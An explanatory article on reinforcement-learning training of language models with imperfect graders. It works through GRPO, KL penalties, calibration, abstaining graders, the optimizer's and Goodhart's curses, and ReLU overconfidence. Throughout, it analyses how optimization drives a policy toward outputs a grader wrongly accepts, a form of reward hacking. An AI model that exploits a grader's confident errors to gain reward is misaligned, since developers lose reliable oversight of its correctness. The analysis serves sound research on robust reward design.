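# How policy optimization finds the outputs a grader is confidently wrong about

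## Graders, confidence and abstention

Much of a language model's training after pre-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly scored answers more likely. For arithmetic, the scorer can be a program that compares the final number with an answer key. Proofs, essays and medical advice usually have no key, so developers often use another model as the scorer. That model makes mistakes, and training reinforces bad answers that it scores highly as well as good ones. One proposed remedy is to have the scorer report its confidence and to give rewards only when that confidence is high.

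Suppose a small model grades the mathematics solutions of a larger and better one. It estimates the probability that each solution is correct, and abstains whenever it is less than 95% confident in its verdict. Before training, the developers check its grades on a few thousand solutions whose correctness they know, and find that at least 95% of the solutions it passes are right. They then train the larger model on the small model's grades for several hundred steps. By the end, the larger model writes different solutions than it did at the start. Are at least 95% of the new solutions that the small model passes also right?

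The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. A grader scores those outputs during training. It can be a reward model fitted to human preferences, a trained verifier, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as judge, or a program. The gold label is the true verdict on an output, taken from an answer key, a trusted checker or careful human review. A false positive occurs when the grader accepts a wrong output, which training then makes more likely. A false negative occurs when the grader rejects a correct output, which then does not receive the reward it should have.

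Gold labels are often more accurate than the training grader's labels but still fallible. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes the cheap verifier that supplies training rewards, the "golden" verifier that evaluates the result, and an oracle that nobody has. It warns that agreement with the golden verifier does not establish correctness. The same caution applies to counts of false positives. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain why, used OpenAI's o4-mini as the reference judge. Of 174 sampled explanations, the training grader passed 2 that o4-mini failed, and failed 94 that o4-mini passed. If o4-mini was right every time, the training grader was very strict and seldom rewarded a wrong explanation.

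### How scores change the policy

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes n outputs to one prompt, the grader scores them all, and the user sees only the output with the highest score. The outputs users see therefore have a different distribution from the outputs the model writes. A single output has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% by score, but the best of 100 has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance. This calculation is the same whether an output reached the top 1% because it was good or because the grader overrated it.

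Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the grader gives 1 to three outputs in a group of eight and 0 to the other five, the accepted outputs have an advantage of about +1.29 and the rejected ones about −0.77. If one of the three is a false positive, it gets the same +1.29 as the correct outputs. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*,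 Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with groups of eight outputs, and 57% of the groups were entirely right or entirely wrong.

Most such training also includes a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy moves from where it started. The quantity to maximize becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence averages, over outputs that the trained policy writes, the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the penalty as a guard against a policy that drifts away and exploits the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. It can be a very light guard. If the typical output has become a hundred times likelier, the logarithm is 4.6, and at the β of 0.001 that Agnihotri and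 Kapoor used, the deduction is less than 0.005 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. The penalty also depends only on distance from the start. Whether the grader is right about the outputs does not enter into it.

### Calibration and coverage

A grader's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict. A grader is calibrated on a given distribution of outputs if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor also require this match to persist as the policy changes. This matters because calibration is an average over outputs, and optimization can disrupt it by changing which outputs are included.

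Ten outputs are enough to show how the usual measures work. Seven are correct, and the grader has scored them as follows.

| Confidence that the output is correct | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of outputs grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 0.14. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between each output's confidence and its correctness, counted as 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Here it is 0.161. Lower is better for both.

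A grader that gives 0.7 to all ten outputs has an ECE of exactly zero, because seven of them are correct, yet it doesn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to decide comparisons. The same grader's Brier score is 0.21, worse than the first grader's. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a grader gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability.

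Developers can repair calibration afterwards. Platt scaling passes the raw score through an S-shaped curve with two parameters, fitted on labelled examples, and temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a single fitted constant. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, points out that corrections which only stretch or shift the scale don't change the order of the outputs, so a wrong output that outranked a correct one still outranks it.

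An abstaining grader gives no verdict when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of outputs on which it gives a verdict. With the first grader and a threshold of 0.9, coverage in the example is 40% and none of the accepted outputs is wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 raises coverage to 70%, with one error among the seven accepted outputs, or 14%. At 0.5 the grader accepts everything, and 30% of what it accepts is wrong. A wrong output accepted above the threshold is a confident error. The developers with the 95% grader care about the rate of confident errors among accepted outputs, which takes a fair amount of data to estimate well. Zero errors in four accepted outputs is very weak evidence that the rate is low. Ruling out an error rate of 5% or more, at the usual 5% significance level, takes 59 accepted outputs in a row without an error.

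Chow's rule (1957) sets the confidence threshold for a classifier with a fixed penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for an abstention, a verdict with confidence p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should give the verdict when p is at least 1 − c. A 95% threshold therefore fits someone who regards twenty abstentions as about as bad as one error. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts how El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out the general trade-off between coverage and error in 2010, and how Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep networks in 2017. This work developed around inputs such as medical scans, which do not change in response to the classifier's threshold. Even so, Rabanser lists shifts in the data among the open problems, because they can lead a model to abstain far too often or to accept cases it has no basis for judging.

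### Three reward designs

The gated reward translates the abstaining grader directly into a training signal. Write p for the grader's probability that an output is correct and t for the threshold, say 0.95. The reward is:

- 1 if p ≥ t (the grader accepts)
- 0 if p ≤ 1 − t (the grader rejects)
- a, a fixed payoff, if p lies in between (the grader abstains)

The reward a for outputs the grader cannot judge affects what the policy learns to write. With a = 0, these outputs get the same reward as rejected ones, so a correct solution gets nothing if its method is too unfamiliar for the grader to judge. A positive a can encourage the policy to write unclearly. If its clearly written attempts at a problem would pass with probability q and otherwise fail, their average reward is q, while an output that leaves the grader undecided always gets a. On problems hard enough that q is below a, the undecidable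 output gets more reward on average. With a negative a, a plain mistake scores higher than a correct answer the grader is unsure about. Developers can also drop the undecided outputs from the GRPO group, which amounts to giving them the average reward of the rest.

Experiments in which the policy can abstain by answering "I don't know" suggest that policies may not respond smoothly to such payoffs, though they bear on a grader's abstention only by analogy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong number, so answering has the higher expected reward when accuracy exceeds λ/(1+λ). With λ at about 9.4, that threshold was 0.90. The model's accuracy when it answered never exceeded 0.80, and it ended up abstaining even on problems it had solved in every sample before training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning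 to Abstain* (2026) fixed the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. At −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, where abstaining has the higher expected reward only if the chance of success is below 5%, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward for abstaining further had little consistent effect.

Under GRPO, a fixed abstention payoff has another drawback: giving it to every solution in a group makes every advantage zero. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by varying the payoff within the group when an answer cannot be certified. The policy writes a group of solutions to a mathematics problem, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, tries to certify the most common final answer. If certification succeeds, solutions with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. Certification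 can fail because the answer is wrong, or because the system could not formalize the problem or find a proof. Rewarding the majority answer anyway would reinforce it even if it were wrong. *JURY-RL* instead assigns rewards that sum to zero across the group, penalizing the unproven majority answer and favouring the more popular minority answers.

The penalized reward has no gate. It subtracts a multiple of the grader's estimated uncertainty from its score:

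reward = mean score − λ × uncertainty

A common estimate of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble of graders trained separately for the same job. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) subtracts the variance of their scores, weighted by λ, from the mean. Suppose four graders all give output A 0.8, while three give output B 1.0 and the fourth gives it 0.4. B has the higher mean, 0.85 against 0.80, but its variance is 0.0675, so with λ = 1 its reward falls to 0.7825, below A's. The paper also tries a harsher version that uses the lowest score in the ensemble, which would give B 0.4. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty from how unfamiliar an output is to a single reward model. In one of its illustrations, the penalty moves a wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000.

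The remaining design uses the grader's confidence as the reward, so an output rated 70% likely to be correct gets 0.7. Agnihotri and Kapoor took a 26-billion-parameter grader, calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers written by other models, froze it, and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Their grader is much larger than the policy, the reverse of the case with the small marker. The design is attractive because, if the grader is calibrated on the policy's current outputs, its average confidence equals the policy's accuracy, and a policy that raises one raises the other. The reward also changes smoothly with confidence. If the grader's confidence in an output rises from 0.94 to 0.96, the reward rises by 0.02, whereas under a 95% gate it would go from a to 1.

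### Supervisors weaker than the policy

Such designs are needed most when the policy is better at the task than any available grader. A weak supervisor still judges many outputs correctly, mostly the easier ones. If its confidence reliably identified those outputs, developers could train on them alone and hope that what the policy learned carried over to problems the supervisor cannot judge.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the standard experiment for this situation, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, trained a large model on the small model's labels, and compared the result with the same large model trained on true labels. The large models trained on the small models' labels often outperformed the small models but did worse than the large models trained on true labels.

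More recent work tries to close the gap by choosing which weak labels to use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model predict whether it can answer a question itself, and uses the weak label only when it predicts that it cannot. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, come closer to an abstaining grader by training a small network to estimate, from the weak teacher's internal activations, the probability that the teacher's answer is correct. They keep only the answers with the highest estimates. On multiple-choice questions, their 0.6-billion-parameter teacher had an average accuracy of about 53%, but 98% of the labels they kept were correct. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the kept labels scored 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for the same student trained on true answers. On a harder mathematics set, with a different teacher, only 69%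 of the kept labels were correct.

In those experiments, the weak labels were all fixed before the student's training began. A grader in reinforcement learning instead scores outputs sampled from the current policy, and each update based on its scores changes the outputs it scores next.

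## How optimization raises the error rate among confidently accepted outputs

Training changes which outputs a grader sees, which could raise or lower its error rate. The rate might fall because an improving policy makes fewer mistakes for the grader to miss. The argument for expecting it to rise starts with a result from decision analysis about choosing the option with the best estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

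In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their simplest example has three options, all truly worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options the expected disappointment is about 2.0, and with a thousand about 3.2.

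The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. It is 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart, according to the correction Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. An error in the original simulation had made the disappointment seem to shrink faster than it does.

Picking the option with the highest estimate can still be a good choice. With true values one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a random guess. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, also notes that the decisions can be fine even when the naive estimate of their value is too optimistic. Someone who only wants the best available answer can accept an overestimate, but it is a problem for developers who use an abstaining grader, because they rely on the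 estimate itself.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. If we then choose the option with the highest corrected estimate, its true value will on average be no lower than estimated. A calibrated confidence is already a corrected estimate of this kind, because 96% of the outputs chosen for scoring 0.96 are correct. But calibration fully protects against the optimizer's curse only if confidence matches accuracy within each prompt, at each score, and on every output that training can reach. Testing calibration on a few thousand of the starting policy's outputs doesn't establish any of these conditions.

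The problem is worse when a grader is less reliable on some outputs than on others. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) showed that the people with the most extreme results may not have the highest expected ability. Similarly, the outputs a grader scores highest may not have the highest expected quality. Suppose that the quality of outputs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the grader's score is quality plus an error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of outputs and 3 for the other 1%. An output that scores 3 has an expected quality of about 2.2, but an output that scores 5 has an expected quality of only about 0.6, because 96% of the outputs with that score come from the badly graded 1%.

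### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional variant, which is essentially the optimizer's curse, selecting for a high measurement also selects for high measurement error. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because the measure was only an approximation fitted to ordinary cases, or because the underlying relationship is different there.

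In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the policy changes a feature that correlates with correctness but doesn't cause it. If correct solutions tend to be long and the grader's score rises with length, a policy can raise its score by padding its solutions without getting more of them right. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning can go wrong without such an agent, because its updates reinforce higher-scoring outputs whether or not they are correct.

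*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, takes its title from Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Even if the measure being optimized, U, is an unbiased estimate of the true value, V, everywhere, a strong search for high U tends to end up where U exceeds V, especially where U is a noisy estimate. In the entry's example, five actions are each worth $10, with estimation errors of about $2, and five are each worth −$20, with errors of about $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the −$20 actions about 90% of the time, and its estimated value is typically about $100.

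The agent can make fewer bad choices by treating U as an uncertain estimate and avoiding actions it is unsure about, provided its uncertainty estimates are right. In the example, if the agent deducts three correct standard deviations from each estimate, its chance of choosing a bad action falls to about 0.3%. If some of the standard deviations are wrong, the search selects for those errors, as it previously selected for errors in the values. Suppose one bad action has a recorded error of $2 when its real error is $100. The chance of a bad choice rises again to about 37%, and with ten such actions it is about 99%.

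Arbital describes two kinds of place where such a search could end up. In one, the agent has underestimated its uncertainty. An abstaining grader does this when it gives a wrong proof a confidence of 0.99. In the other, the agent is rightly certain about its formal target, but the target differs from what people wanted. A grader would be in this position if it predicted human raters' approval almost perfectly on outputs that fool the raters. Enough caution would avoid both, but Arbital warns that an agent that cautious might never act. A grader that cautious would abstain on nearly everything.

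The argument is looser than it may appear, and according to the entry, nobody has written out the exact conditions under which it applies. The entry also includes a counterexample from Garrabrant: if U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V, and V will probably be very high. Whether optimization raises a grader's error rate therefore depends on the reward and on which outputs the grader gets wrong. For training with a KL penalty, it is possible to work out whether the error rate rises.

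### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution for each prompt. Write r for the reward, and define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r in the objective gives

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

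Z(x) does not depend on the policy π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore largest when π = π*, the policy that multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a gated reward gives 1 to every accepted output and 0 to everything else. For each prompt, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. If the starting policy writes 120 correct accepted outputs for every wrong accepted one, so does the optimal policy. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as β goes to zero, this policy becomes the starting policy restricted to accepted outputs, which is the distribution a user would get by resampling until the grader accepted something.

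Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the matching result for sampling without training. Let a be the probability that an output is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If the model writes N outputs and the user gets a random accepted one, the user gets a correct output with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

When the model writes more samples, the grader is more likely to accept at least one, but the accuracy of the accepted samples stays at a/s.

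Within a single prompt, training on a gated reward makes accepted errors and accepted correct outputs more frequent by the same factor, so it does not by itself raise the error rate among accepted outputs. The common claim that optimization selects for a grader's errors is therefore false in this case.

### Hard prompts supply more of the accepted outputs

Training could raise the error rate by changing which prompts the accepted outputs come from. Suppose 90% of the prompts are easy and 10% are hard. On the easy prompts, 60% of the starting policy's outputs are correct and accepted, and 0.5% are wrong and accepted. On the hard prompts, the figures are 1% and 2%.

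| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Correct and accepted, before training | 60% | 1% | 54.1% |
| Wrong and accepted, before training | 0.5% | 2% | 0.65% |
| Share of all accepted outputs, before training | 99.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Errors among accepted outputs, before training | 0.8% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| Share of all accepted outputs, after training | 90% | 10% | 100% |
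| Errors among accepted outputs, after training | 0.8% | 66.7% | 7.4% |

Before training, the error rate is 0.65 / (54.1 + 0.65), or 1.2%. After strong optimization, the grader accepts every output, and the mix of right and wrong among accepted outputs for each prompt is the same as before. The error rate is now 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 66.7%, or 7.4%. It rises because accepted outputs became 33 times as common on the hard prompts but only 1.65 times as common on the easy prompts, where the grader already accepted 60.5%. The grader met a standard of 95% correct among accepted outputs before training and now fails it, even though it still judges each output the same way.

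By most measures this training run was a success. Outputs that were both correct and accepted rose from 54% of the total to nearly 93%. But the grader's approval became less reliable as the policy improved, and a developer watching only the average reward would not notice.

The grader in this example is not much worse at judging hard prompts. If it accepts every correct output, it passes about 1.3% of the wrong outputs on easy prompts and 2% on hard ones. The error rate among accepted outputs rises from 0.8% on easy prompts to 66.7% on hard ones mostly because the policy rarely gets a hard prompt right. Any grader that passes some wrong outputs will have this problem on prompts the policy almost never solves.

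Problems that a model almost never solves are common. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tested on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

An ordinary calibration test would probably not reveal this problem. Of 2,000 outputs from the starting policy, the grader would accept about 1,095, and only about six of those would come from hard prompts. Training relies on comparing outputs to the same prompt, and pooling prompts can make a grader look better at this than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar found that a correct output outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when outputs were pooled across tasks, and 75% of the time within a task. The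 pooled figure partly reflected the verifier giving higher scores to tasks that were easier to solve.

Developers could check for this before training. They don't need gold labels to find the prompts where the grader accepts few outputs, so they can spend their labelling budget on the outputs it accepts for those prompts.

### Wrong outputs with the highest confidence

When confidence itself is the reward, optimization can raise the error rate among accepted outputs to a single prompt, which the gate prevented. Suppose that of every 100 accepted outputs to a prompt, 98 are correct and score 0.96, while 2 are wrong and score 0.99. Before normalization, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each wrong output by exp(0.99/β) and of each correct one by exp(0.96/β). With β at 0.01, the ratio of wrong to correct outputs grows by a factor of exp(0.03/0.01), or about 20. It goes from 2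 to 98 to about 40 to 98, so the wrong share rises from 2% to about 29%.

Average confidence rises from 0.961 to 0.969 while accuracy falls from 98% to 71%. A gate at 0.95 would have given all 100 outputs the same reward and kept the error rate at 2%.

The grader in this example is always wrong when it gives a score of 0.99. A standard calibration test would probably miss this. If a single bin covers scores from 0.95 to 1, its average confidence is 96.1% and its accuracy is 98%, so the grader appears underconfident by about two points.

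Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the highest-scoring output approaches the grader's accuracy at the very top of its score range, regardless of the average accuracy of accepted outputs. In the example, the best of 16 is wrong 28% of the time and the best of 100 is wrong 87% of the time, because a single wrong output can outscore all the correct ones in the sample.

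*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) computes expected calibration error and the Brier score on the outputs that best-of-n selects, which would reveal this problem. For the best of 100 outputs, average confidence would be about 0.99 and accuracy about 13%.

### Outputs the starting policy almost never writes

Both examples so far involve errors that a large enough calibration set would contain. Optimization can also make a kind of output common that no calibration set of practical size would include.

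A prompt might be so hard that the grader accepts only one type of output, which is wrong and which the starting policy writes one time in a million. With a gated reward and β at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of that type by exp(20), or about 485 million, before rescaling. After rescaling, the type makes up 99.8% of the outputs. A calibration set with 3,000 of the starting policy's outputs to that prompt would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one example.

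When there are other accepted outputs to compete with, a rare type needs a higher reward to overtake them. If it starts with probability q, and the ordinary outputs make up nearly all the rest, it catches up with them when its reward is higher by

β × log(1/q)

For a one-in-a-million type, the required reward advantage is 0.14 at a β of 0.01 and 0.014 at a β of 0.001. Suppose the reward is the grader's confidence, and the grader gives ordinary correct solutions 0.96 and a very strange wrong one 0.98. That 0.02 gap is enough at the smaller β. This could realistically happen, because neural graders can be very confident about unfamiliar outputs.

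This is a clear case of extremal Goodhart. A confidence of 0.98 on an output unlike anything in the calibration set is an extrapolation, which may be right, but the calibration data can't test it. The formula describes the end point of optimization, and a run may not reach it, because training can only reinforce outputs the policy has written. With eight samples per prompt, a run may never produce a one-in-a-million type of output unless less extreme versions of it also get slightly more reward than similar outputs.

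More ordinary changes in the outputs could also make graders less reliable. Across three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that verifiers pass a larger share of wrong programs when the model writing them is more capable. For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar attributes this to a threshold that no longer suits the outputs. The comparison is between different models, so it only suggests what might happen as a single policy improves during training.

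### Why a higher threshold may not help

A natural response to all this is to demand more confidence, say 99% in place of 95%. Whether that works depends on how the grader behaves at the strict end of its range. The usual way to describe this is the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct outputs that a grader accepts, T, against the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, F, as the threshold moves. If a proportion p of the outputs to a prompt are correct, the accuracy of the accepted outputs is

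pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Only the ratio of T to F matters here, so raising the threshold, which lowers both, helps only if F falls proportionally faster. Dorner and colleagues show that as the threshold rises and F approaches zero, accuracy approaches a limit set by the slope of the curve at that end. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. Otherwise, a steeper slope gives a higher limit, and a slope of 1 gives a limit of p, the accuracy without the filter.

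The required slope is much higher for harder prompts. For 95% of accepted outputs to be correct, the grader must be about 13 times as likely to accept a correct output as a wrong one when the policy is right 60% of the time, and about 1,900 times as likely when the policy is right 1% of the time.

Raising the threshold can increase the error rate. In the example where wrong outputs score 0.99 and correct ones score 0.96, moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 removes every correct output and keeps every wrong one. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows a milder version of this effect in a simple model where performance is skill plus noise. As selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall.

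A stricter threshold also reduces the number of accepted errors less than it seems to. Before training, it may cut accepted outputs on hard prompts from 3% to 0.3%. Training then makes the outputs that still pass more common, and with weak KL control it can cancel the whole reduction. If two-thirds of the remaining 0.3% are still wrong, the trained policy will be wrong two-thirds of the time on those prompts, the same as with the looser threshold.

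Developers can't safely extrapolate from lenient thresholds either. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, accuracy could eventually reach either 0 or 100% as the threshold rises, whatever the grader's record at lower thresholds. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well under light selection, but their results diverged under heavier selection. The researchers suggest that the same limit might apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning, since a gated reward leads towards the same distribution as resampling. That inference from the formula is reasonable, but their experiments tested only sampling.

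Their analysis also shows when the pessimistic argument doesn't apply. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that the ratio of correct to wrong outputs never falls as the score rises, best-of-n can't lose accuracy as n grows. The example in which wrong outputs get the highest scores violates this condition about as badly as possible. Dorner and colleagues found some non-concavity in a real verifier, Llama-3.2-3B, but resampling until the score passed a threshold still worked well there. However, concavity on every prompt doesn't prevent the rise from 1.2% to 7.4%, which comes from the mix of prompts.

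Taking a majority vote among several judges is another way to be stricter, and it has a similar limitation. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. When most judges share a mistake, adding votes tends to confirm it. Voting lowers the achievable accuracy if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances, which happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

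### When the argument fails

All three examples assume that if the grader accepts a wrong output once, it will accept it again. If the grader's errors are instead independent of the output, optimization lowers the error rate among accepted outputs. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. A correct output then earns an average reward of 0.9, and a wrong one earns 0.1. With β at 0.1, a policy that starts out right 1% of the time ends up right 97% of the time, and errors among accepted outputs fall from 92% to about 0.4%.

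A strong KL penalty also prevents most of the increase in the error rate among accepted outputs. The table shows this rate under the optimal policy for the first two examples.

| β | Gated reward, easy and hard prompts | Confidence as reward, scores of 0.96 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 7.4% | 29% |
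| 0.001 | 7.4% | nearly 100% |

The penalty also limits what the policy learns. At a β of 1, the grader accepts only 8% of the outputs on hard prompts, up from 3%, so the policy has learned almost nothing there, good or bad. A penalty that protects one reward design may also be far too weak for another. A β of 0.1 holds the confidence reward's error rate to 2.7%, because the rewards differ by only 0.03, but it has no effect on the gated reward's error rate, because passing and failing differ by a full point.

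The error rate also depends on how easily the policy can reach correct outputs. On the easy prompts in the first example, it stayed at 0.8% however hard the policy optimized, because correct outputs dominated the accepted set from the start. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the related point that, in sampling, the loss from using an imperfect verifier depends on both the verifier's ROC curve and how much probability the generator gives to good outputs.

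The formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. What it learns on easy prompts can therefore make it better at hard ones. Suppose this raises the share of outputs on hard prompts that are correct and accepted from 1% to 20%, while the share that are wrong and accepted stays at 2%. If training then proceeds as before until the grader accepts every output, the overall error rate is 1.7% instead of 7.4%.

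## Why neural graders stay confident on unfamiliar outputs

In several of the examples above, the grader gave its highest confidence to outputs unlike anything in its training data. Ideally, a grader that has never seen a kind of output would give it a confidence near 50% and abstain. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, give high confidence instead.

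### Confidence far from the training data

A ReLU network passes its input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer gives every class a number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the classes are "accept" and "reject", the probability of "accept" is

1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the accept logit minus the reject logit. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%.

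As long as the same units in a ReLU network output zero, the network is an affine function of its input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The possible patterns of zeros divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, with one affine function in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some α the point stays in one region. There, each logit is a fixed slope times α, plus a constant. Unless the two classes have the same slope, the gap between their logits grows without limit and the confidence in one class tends to 1.

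Suppose x already lies in the last region, where the accept logit is 0.5α and the reject logit is 0.3α + 1.

| α | Accept logit | Reject logit | Gap | Confidence in "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 99.99% |

The network may have had no training examples near α = 50. Its confidence there comes from extending a slope it learned elsewhere.

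The theorem holds for almost every starting input if inputs can grow without limit and no two classes have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues regard the second condition as very weak. The theorem doesn't hold for radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples and give every class nearly equal probability far from their data.

Temperature scaling doesn't help. With a temperature of 2, the example still reaches 95% confidence, at α = 35 instead of 20. Letting the grader abstain when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence here is high.

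Hein and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Scaling pushed many of the images outside the valid range of pixel values. After the researchers projected them back into that range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

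### Two repairs and their limits

The first repair is to train the network to have low confidence on noise images. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with these images and penalized the network for confidence on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to maximize the network's confidence, then penalized that confidence. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so complete uncertainty would be a confidence of 0.10.

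| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The stronger version works very well on noise without reducing accuracy. It doesn't help in the last row, where the photographs look like the training data but come from different classes. The theorem also still applies. The repaired networks still reached 99.9% confidence when noise images were scaled up, though usually at larger scaling factors.

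*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit of this class is a weighted sum of the squares of the network's internal features, with positive weights, so it eventually outgrows the ordinary logits, which are linear in those features. If the extra logit in the example were 0.01α², it would overtake the accept logit at α = 50, and at α = 100 it would be 100 while the accept logit would be 50.

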